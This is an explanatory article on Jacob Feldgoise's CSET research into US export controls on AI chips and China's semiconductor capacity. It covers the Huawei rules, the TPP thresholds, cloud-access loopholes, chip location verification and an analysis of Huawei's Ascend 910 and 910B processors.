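# Jacob Feldgoise on chip export controls and China's semiconductor capacity

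## Feldgoise's work and the US controls on chips for China

Jacob Feldgoise is a senior data research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. He studies the supply chain for AI chips, the US export controls on it, and the workforce behind new technologies. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places or buyers. The United States has used them since 2019 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, and since 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them out of China as a whole. Feldgoise's work addresses what the rules actually cover and how far China can make the same goods for itself. He does much of this work jointly, most often with Hanna Dohmen, a colleague at CSET.

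### From talent to chips

Before he worked on chips, Feldgoise studied the competition for talent between the United States and China. According to CSET, he took a degree in policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University, with a second major in science, technology and public policy and a minor in Chinese studies. He studied Mandarin in Shanghai on a Boren scholarship and worked for the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives and for the Massachusetts attorney general. After graduating, he became a James C. Gaither Junior Fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. By then he had co-written CSET papers on talent and briefed the House and Senate Armed Services Committees on the findings.

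Those early papers mostly supply figures that had been missing from debates in Washington. One, from April 2020, estimates how many foreign PhD graduates in science and engineering intend to stay in the United States, by field and nationality. Another estimates how many Chinese nationals study those subjects at American universities. A third traces the careers of nearly 3,600 people who won awards under the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state programme for recruiting young scientists from abroad.

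Computing power first appears in Feldgoise's list of publications in November 2022, with an opinion piece on its role in AI progress that he wrote with Krystal Jackson, Karson Elmgren and Andrew Critch. In May 2023 he and his co-authors asked whether the US government could stop Chinese users from renting, through cloud services, the chips they could not buy. He went on to publish explanations of the export rules, then work on Huawei's processors and on chipmaking tools, and then a report with Dohmen and Kyle Miller on verifying a chip's location. CSET says the report covers how verification methods can and cannot improve the enforcement of export controls. Feldgoise has also continued to work on talent, including on a March 2025 report for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, about recruiting AI specialists from abroad.

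### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia and AMD, both American, design AI chips using specialised software, most of it American. They lay out tens of billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wiring between them. Huawei does the same work in China. Most chip designers own no factory for advanced chips, so they send the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes the great majority of the world's most advanced AI processors. The leading foundry in China is SMIC.

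The foundry builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on it with light, a step called lithography, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and a single flaw can ruin it, so foundries track their yield, the share of chips from a production run that work. The industry labels each generation of this process with a figure in nanometres. A smaller figure means smaller, more closely packed transistors, and so more computing for the same area and electricity, although the figure no longer measures any part of the chip.

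The machines for all this come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell equipment that deposits films, etches them and inspects the result. Tokyo Electron in Japan supplies coating machines and competes with the American companies in several other kinds of equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to print its finest layers. China has its own toolmakers, which find lithography the hardest step to supply.

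A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so makers of AI chips place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most HBM, and Micron in the United States makes the rest of what American chip companies buy. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring and seals them into one unit. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan as well.

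Policy analysts use the word chokepoint for a step held by so few suppliers that their governments can deny it to others. The chip supply chain has several, and the United States does not control all of them. American companies lead in design, design software and many of the tools, but the most important factories are in Taiwan, most of the memory is Korean and the decisive lithography machine is Dutch. A ban on exports from the United States alone would miss much of what a Chinese chip company needs. Much of the legal history of the controls consists of Washington's attempts to restrict supplies from other countries too.

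### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of organisations called the Entity List. Exports to these organisations need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

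Huawei went on the US Entity List on 16 May 2019, together with 68 affiliates in 26 countries and territories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a US indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, which included supplying American goods and banking services to Iran without a licence. Officials added the affiliates because they expected Huawei to use them to get round its own listing. Anyone sending the company items subject to US export rules now needed a licence, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, which means it would refuse them unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise.

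This left a large gap, because a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan to Huawei's design was not an American export, and TSMC could generally go on delivering it. BIS targeted such chips with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that factories abroad make with US technology. The rule had existed for decades. The version aimed at Huawei took effect on 15 May 2020 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, four days later, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020). It covered foreign-made chips produced using both Huawei's own designs or technology and certain kinds of American software or equipment. Advanced foundries everywhere depend on American equipment, so a Taiwanese factory now needed the US government's permission to make Huawei's chips.

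Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies until 17 August 2020, when the Commerce Department (2020) extended the rule to those purchases. The rule now applied if a foreign-made item based on US technology would go into a Huawei product, or if a listed Huawei company was the buyer, intermediary or end user. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said Huawei had been working through third parties to get American technology. BIS added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List the same day.

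### From one company to a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went from restricting named companies to restricting China. It set out the new rules and the reasons for them in a release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). According to the bureau, China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

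Half of the package dealt with finished goods. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips or computers that contained them, or to supply any controlled item for a Chinese supercomputer. BIS also wrote new foreign direct product rules, so that the controls on chips and supercomputers would extend to foreign-made goods.

The other half dealt with the means of production. A licence became necessary for items going to any factory in China that made chips beyond set thresholds:

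- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, meaning transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, the memory that stores files, with 128 layers or more.

Chinese-owned factories above these thresholds faced a presumption of denial. BIS would decide case by case for factories in China owned by foreign multinationals. American citizens and companies needed a licence to support certain advanced production in China, even if the goods involved were not American. BIS also restricted items that Chinese firms could use to develop their own chipmaking tools. The tool controls took effect immediately, the limits on American personnel on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

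The US controls on AI chips and on chipmaking machines depend on each other. Banning only the chips would mainly delay China while it used imported machines to build up its own production. If the US banned only the machines, China would have little need to produce AI chips because it could still buy them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its controls on both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 17 October 2023, and announced the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Among other things, it changed how it decides which chips are too powerful to sell.

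The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and new controls on the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly that the paperwork would hold back American companies and that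 dozens of friendly countries would resent their second-tier status.

Formally withdrawing the rule took another eighteen months. Parts of it had written older BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster noted that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI processor, and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into its regulations on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for applications to export these chips to China with case-by-case review.

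The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the measure of computing speed in the US rules, adjusted for the bit length of the numbers a chip handles. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exporter must certify several things about each application. The sale must not delay American customers' orders, and production for China must not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples there before the goods leave. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

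BIS also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that US customers have received for domestic use. It wanted the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities from overtaking America's. The cap does keep shipments of any single product to China below the American volume, but the more H200s American customers buy, the more Nvidia may apply to send to China.

The opening was narrower than the announcement suggested, because it applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to the foreign sites of companies headquartered in China. In a BIS statement, Kessler defended allowing sales by arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", but the Biden-era rules reflected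 a judgement that the military risk of selling chips of this class outweighed the commercial gain.

For half a year the decision produced almost no trade. On 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Buyers needed Chinese approval as well as an American licence, because Beijing had its own licensing system. In August the Chinese authorities approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

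Sales then rose quickly and stopped again. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. By 17 November, although the US still permitted the sales, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and included no such sales in its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). There is therefore only about one quarter of substantial trade from which to judge the H200 policy's effects.

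As of December 2026, US policy is looser than two years earlier on direct sales of chips up to the H200's class, but tighter on ways around the controls. Chips above the January limits still face a presumption of denial. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centres outside China, and in the same document formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on 29 November that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

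### The evidence Feldgoise uses

Feldgoise and his co-authors use four main kinds of evidence about this policy. They compare the wording of the rules with the specifications of real chips, which can establish which products need a licence, including some that officials probably never meant to cover, but not whether exporters obey. They use technical documents on Huawei's processors to learn how a particular chip is built and how well it should perform, though these documents are a poor guide to how many Huawei can produce. To track China's progress in making its own chipmaking tools, they use toolmakers' revenues, which show which companies are winning sales and in which kinds of machine. A sale does not prove that the machine can make advanced chips. The fourth kind is policy argument about what Washington should do, as in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article by Dohmen, Feldgoise and Charles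 Kupchan, and its conclusions depend on how one weighs security against commercial cost as well as on the data.

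## Checking the rules against real chips, and enforcing them

Nvidia found a legal way around the October 2022 chip controls within about a month. BIS had restricted chips that combined high computing speed with an interconnect (the link through which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the computing speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did much the same with its faster H100.

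BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the interconnect test. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the text of the 2023 rule, one commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the earlier version. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. In December 2023, Hanna Dohmen and Feldgoise worked out the new rule's consequences in a CSET analysis that applied its criteria to more than 100 chips.

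### Three criteria and two chips

The first criterion is total processing performance, which the rule defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Manufacturers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet speed by the bit length. A chip has a speed for each bit length it handles, and the highest result counts. The calculation uses speeds for dense matrices, not the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for matrices with many zeros.

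The second criterion, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. A BIS official clarified in November 2023 that the area includes the memory caches on those dies but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The third criterion is whether the company designed or marketed the chip for datacentres. To judge this, BIS looks at features such as high-bandwidth sockets and at the company's publicity.

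Dohmen and Feldgoise offered a plausible reason for this combination. A Chinese developer could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. On its own, the lower threshold would have caught discontinued datacentre chips and gaming cards. Density separates new, efficient chips from old ones, and the datacentre test separates AI processors from gaming hardware.

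| Type of chip | Full licence | Lighter tier |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Other | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more |

For chips in the lighter tier, the exporter applies to BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China or another country under a US arms embargo, and needs no licence for other destinations. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, falls in this tier.

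The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits its speed doubles to 624 trillion and the TPP stays the same. Its die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. It needs a full licence under either of the two tests for datacentre chips. The A800 does too, because its slower interconnect changes neither its TPP nor its density.

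Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and under these criteria the chip needed no licence. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its die is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the first route into the lighter tier, and its density is too low for the second.

The three criteria also left out memory, even though a processor often spends its time waiting for memory when a model is generating text. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all, and the January 2026 policy on the H200 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

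A company cannot avoid the controls by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because the calculation applies to the whole board. The October 2022 rule already worked this way.

The criteria can be too broad as well as too narrow. CSET reported in August 2024 that the rules were covering ordinary CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run servers. The formula does not depend on the type of processor. Companies market server CPUs for datacentres, foundries make the newest ones with advanced processes, and many now contain circuits for matrix arithmetic. A chip that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 1,600.

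Dohmen and Feldgoise could not calculate the density of some chips because they could not find the die area. They also left open whether the rule would slow China's military use of AI. In the short term, they expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles and weaker chips, and to look harder for domestic suppliers.

### Which countries and which companies

The 2022 controls on chips covered China and Macau. In 2023, BIS added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. It also began requiring a licence for controlled chips, wherever they would be used, if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Dohmen and Feldgoise, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to deal with circumvention.

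Their examples show how much a buyer's ownership affects licensing. BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. It would probably decide an application for Tencent's subsidiary in Germany on its merits. Baidu's subsidiary in Vietnam could receive an RTX 4090 without a licence.

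The headquarters rule caused confusion in 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the older requirement still applied, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained. That requirement had been in force for two and a half years. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end processors through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

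### The warning sign for foundries

A Chinese company can also design a powerful chip itself and send the files to a foundry abroad. The 2023 rule required a licence for the files if the designer had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country, used American design software and was designing a chip above the thresholds. But foundries had no technology for determining TPP or density from a design file, so they relied mainly on what the customer told them.

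BIS therefore gave foundries a "red flag" that required them to investigate if the files showed that a customer's product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100, with about 54 billion transistors, is roughly the size of chip BIS had in mind. Foundries could ask more questions, meet the customer or examine the product in detail. Dohmen and Feldgoise noted that companies often go well beyond the text of the regulations, because a firm is liable for a violation that any of its employees knows about. They concluded that the red flag had probably made evasion "significantly more difficult" for Chinese designers.

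That forecast was too optimistic. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Some of the orders may have predated the red flag, so the number does not measure how often it failed. BIS's own response is better evidence. In January 2025 it told foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled datacentre chip unless the designer had approved status or other specified evidence showed otherwise. The customer and the foundry now had to show that there was no problem, whereas under the red flag production could go ahead until someone noticed one. BIS tightened the presumption again in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, by narrowing the ways foundries and packaging companies could overcome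 it for designers without approved or authorised status.

### Renting instead of buying

Dohmen and Feldgoise pointed to a larger gap in the 2023 rule. It stopped Chinese companies from freely buying advanced chips for their data centres abroad, but they could still rent time on the same chips from a cloud provider based elsewhere, including an American one. Before the rule came out, Feldgoise had examined this problem in a two-part series that CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published in 2023. He and Dohmen later sent BIS a comment on proposed identity checks for cloud customers.

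They expected BIS to address cloud access within a year of their December 2023 analysis, but it took almost three years. In the meantime, renting became what the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called "a path of least resistance" for companies cut off from physical chips. When BIS adopted a policy in January 2026 that allowed H200 sales under licence, it required applicants to list remote users who were located in China or seven other places, or had parent companies there, according to the Federal Register (2026). This requirement applied only to exporters seeking licences under the new policy.

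BIS announced a general rule in mid-November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres "in third countries". The timing was partly due to a scandal. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the announcement, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

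The rule controls the chips themselves and does not count renting them as an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models.

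Morrison Foerster's analysis describes several provisions against workarounds. Data centres that share workloads through a network count as one. The requirement also applies to later transfers, so an operator cannot import chips for a European customer and then switch them to a Chinese one above the threshold. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies.

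Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to qualifying American-owned users are exempt. Tang reported that overseas data centres serving customers from China and certain other countries must identify the end users.

This closes much of the gap that Dohmen and Feldgoise identified. But because the rule works through exports and transfers abroad, it does not seem to cover rentals of chips that stay in the United States. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would extend export controls to remote access. BIS is taking comments on its own rule until 19 January 2027, and it is too early to know how much Chinese rental the rule will stop.

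### Checking where a chip is

All these rules depend on the government's ability to find out where chips go after export, and often it cannot. Chips may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and most are made outside the United States, where American investigators cannot easily reach them. BIS relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, voluntary disclosures and overseas inspections.

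Nobody knows how much smuggling this misses. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that prosecutions and journalism had revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. The true volume is twice the known volume if half of all smuggling goes undetected, and ten times the known volume if 90% does. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It was unsure how much smuggling had gone undetected and how many of the chips reported missing had reached China.

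Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Dohmen compared methods for tracking chips in a 2026 CSET report, *Tracking AI Chips*. The methods were physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite signals, the network a chip connects to, or the time a chip takes to answer a signal, which is called ping-based location verification. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria, and that the other methods were not secure enough.

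Ping-based verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, as Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,500 kilometres each way, even at the speed of light. Mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip cannot be there.

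The method gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance, not its exact position. Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so a slow reply does not prove smuggling. A chip that fails to reply may be in China, or it may be broken or switched off. Feldgoise said the method had "serious limitations", and he and his co-authors recommended following up suspicious cases with physical inspections.

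The cost-benefit study simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any of them. CSET's summary of the study recommends a ping-based system with a small number of inspections. The consistent result is useful because so many of the inputs are uncertain, but the scenarios are simulated, and the ranking still depends on the range of assumptions tested. The comparison also doesn't establish how many smugglers would give up, an effect whose size Feldgoise called "unknowable".

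Other researchers had reached a similar ranking. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judged on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and video inspections cheaper but easier to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only timing scheme would cost under $1 million. That is tiny beside the value of the trade, but the estimate doesn't cover what investigators would spend following up the results.

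### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms, which could include periodic location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill became eligible for a vote by the full House on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence authorisation act.

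In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed the interview from MIT Technology Review, noted that Nvidia had not confirmed his account. But in December 2025 the company had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It now looks hard to dispute that some form of the technology is feasible, but it is less clear how well a mandatory system would work against people trying to defeat it.

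Nvidia has also said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, says the bill does not require kill switches or any other mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions. That addresses the fear of a forced shutdown better than it addresses foreign customers' dislike of reporting to Washington. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve American supremacy in AI. In the same report, Feldgoise argued that tracking could deter smugglers.

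An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a chip's location means little without context. A processor in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. This is correct, and better timing would not help. Location checks help against smuggling, but finding out who rents a chip requires customer records, which data centres must provide under the November rule.

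Both kinds of enforcement also need people at BIS. According to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), Feldgoise contributed to a Bloomberg article in April 2026 about how staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and policy changes at the bureau could slow American efforts to export more AI chips. Seven months later BIS added licence requirements for five more countries, several of them large markets for data centres. A ping system would give the bureau's investigators more leads to follow, and an unanswered ping to a chip in Malaysia, for example, would be of little use unless someone went there to check.

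## What technical documents show about Huawei's AI chips

Huawei discloses little about how it manufactures its Ascend AI processors, but technical documents for the chips and the servers that use them give many of their specifications. In a 2024 study for CSET, Feldgoise and Dohmen used these documents, including ones for more than 20 server products, to compare two generations of Ascend chip. TSMC made the earlier chip, the Ascend 910, which Huawei released in 2019. The Ascend 910B first appeared in documents in October 2022, two years after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Feldgoise and Dohmen attributed its manufacture to SMIC. The comparison could therefore suggest how losing TSMC had affected Huawei's chips. Huawei has since released two more generations, the 910C and the 950, so the study now describes an early stage of the Ascend line.

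Server documents are useful because dividing a total for the machine by its number of chips often gives the figure for one chip. A specification listed by CMC, a Canadian organisation that supports microelectronics research, gives 2,560 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) for a server with eight Ascend 910s, or 320 TFLOPS each.

### The 910 and the 910B

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
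| Top speed on 16-bit numbers | 320 TFLOPS | 400 TFLOPS |
| Active AI cores | 30–32 | 20–25 |
| Units in each core | one matrix, one vector | one matrix, two vector |
| Maximum memory bandwidth | 1,228 gigabytes per second | 1,600 gigabytes per second |
| Cache shared by the whole chip | 32 megabytes | 192 megabytes |

An AI core is a block of circuitry that the designer repeats across the chip. Its matrix unit does the large multiplications that make up most AI work, and its vector units handle simpler operations on lists of numbers. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought Huawei had added a second vector unit because a single one was slowing down the matrix unit. The 910's rated speed was about the same as that of Nvidia's A100 (312 TFLOPS), but they noted that it fell short in practice.

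They calculated the speed of each 910B model as follows:

TFLOPS = 8,704 × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

Each core does 8,704 operations per clock cycle, and the clock speed in GHz is the number of cycles per second, in billions. The 910B3 has 20 cores, so at 1.8 GHz it should reach 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000, or about 313 TFLOPS, which is the speed Huawei reported. However, Huawei's document gave the clock speed as 1.65 GHz, which would yield only 287 TFLOPS. Feldgoise and Dohmen treated the 1.65 GHz figure as an error because the slower 910B4 had the same number of cores and clock speed. They used the 910B2's 1.8 GHz instead. They are probably right, but they chose that value because it fitted, so the match does not independently confirm the formula.

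### Where the extra 80 TFLOPS came from

Feldgoise and Dohmen attributed 40 of the 80 TFLOPS increase from the 910 to the 910B to a higher clock speed, 20 to the additional vector unit in each core and 20 to a change in how Huawei calculated speed. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the 910 but included the vector units for the 910B. By their calculation, the 910 would have reached 340 TFLOPS under the newer method, so only 60 of the 80 were a real improvement.

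This split does not follow from their own formula. The 910's matrix unit does 4,096 multiply-and-add operations per cycle, according to TechInsights, a firm that analyses chips. That makes 8,192 operations. If the 910B's matrix unit is the same, the remaining 512 of its 8,704 operations come from two vector units, at 256 each. A 910 with 32 cores must then run at about 1.22 GHz to reach 320 TFLOPS, and a 910B with 25 cores at about 1.84 GHz to reach 400. One can get from one chip to the other in four steps:

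- Counting the 910's single vector unit raises its speed from 320 to 330 TFLOPS.
- Adding a second vector unit to each core raises it to 340.
- Cutting the cores from 32 to 25 lowers it to 266.
- Raising the clock speed to 1.84 GHz brings it to 400.

The accounting change and the extra vector unit therefore add about 10 TFLOPS each, half the study's figures. The higher clock speed adds 134 TFLOPS, and the loss of seven cores subtracts 74. Both numbers would be larger if the clock change were calculated first, but the net gain would still be 60. The 910 had one vector unit per core, and the study's figure of 340 TFLOPS for that chip would be correct if it had two per core.

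The correction raises the real improvement from 60 to 70 TFLOPS. The 910B is still only about 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, as Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded. The whole chip does about 20% less work per cycle, but Huawei more than made up for this by running the remaining cores about 50% faster.

### The missing cores

Feldgoise and Dohmen offered two explanations for the lower core count. The 910B might still have had 32 cores, of which only 20 to 25 worked because SMIC's yield was poor. Chip companies often switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip. Alternatively, Huawei might have designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

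They illustrated the second explanation by calculating how many dies fit on a wafer. The 910's main die measures 456 square millimetres, so 120 fit. Removing six cores would shrink the die to 422 square millimetres, so 131 would fit, a gain of 9%. They warned that the real calculation was more complicated because Huawei had also enlarged the cache.

Photographs of the dies count against both explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported that the 910B's die has 25 cores and measures 666 square millimetres. It does not have seven hidden cores, and it is 46% larger than the old die. Only about 80 910B dies fit on a wafer, according to Gregory Allen's 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

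Poor yield may still explain why Huawei sold versions with only 20 or 24 of the die's 25 cores active, but not why the number of cores on the die fell from 32 to 25. The larger cache takes up space, and Tom's Hardware suggested that SMIC's process might pack transistors less densely than TSMC's. Huawei may have left out cores to stop an already very large die from growing further.

### What "slowed" has to be compared with

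The study concluded that US export controls had "almost certainly slowed" Huawei. Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made in China, and the new version was only slightly faster. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia tripled the speed of its chips from the A100 to the H100, and AMD did the same from the MI250X to the MI300X.

Judging whether the controls slowed Huawei requires a comparison with what it would have achieved if TSMC had gone on making its chips. The two years between Huawei's generations are not enough to show a slowdown, because Nvidia took about as long, and Huawei might have fallen behind Nvidia anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened with TSMC, but Huawei had brought out the 910 before Nvidia's A100, and Allen judged that Huawei was "poised to meaningfully challenge Nvidia in China" before the 2020 controls. Biren, a Chinese company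 that could still use TSMC, announced the BR100 in 2022. It was allegedly the fastest AI chip on the market when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. With TSMC, Huawei could also have moved to a more advanced process, as Nvidia did for the H100. The controls therefore very likely slowed Huawei, but the study's data cannot show by how much.

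### The chips TSMC made after all

Later evidence weakened the study's account of SMIC. TSMC was still making Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei obtained them through front companies. CSIS, citing government officials, put the number at more than 2 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, later put it at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They thought Huawei had relied on these dies through 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, a later teardown of a 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

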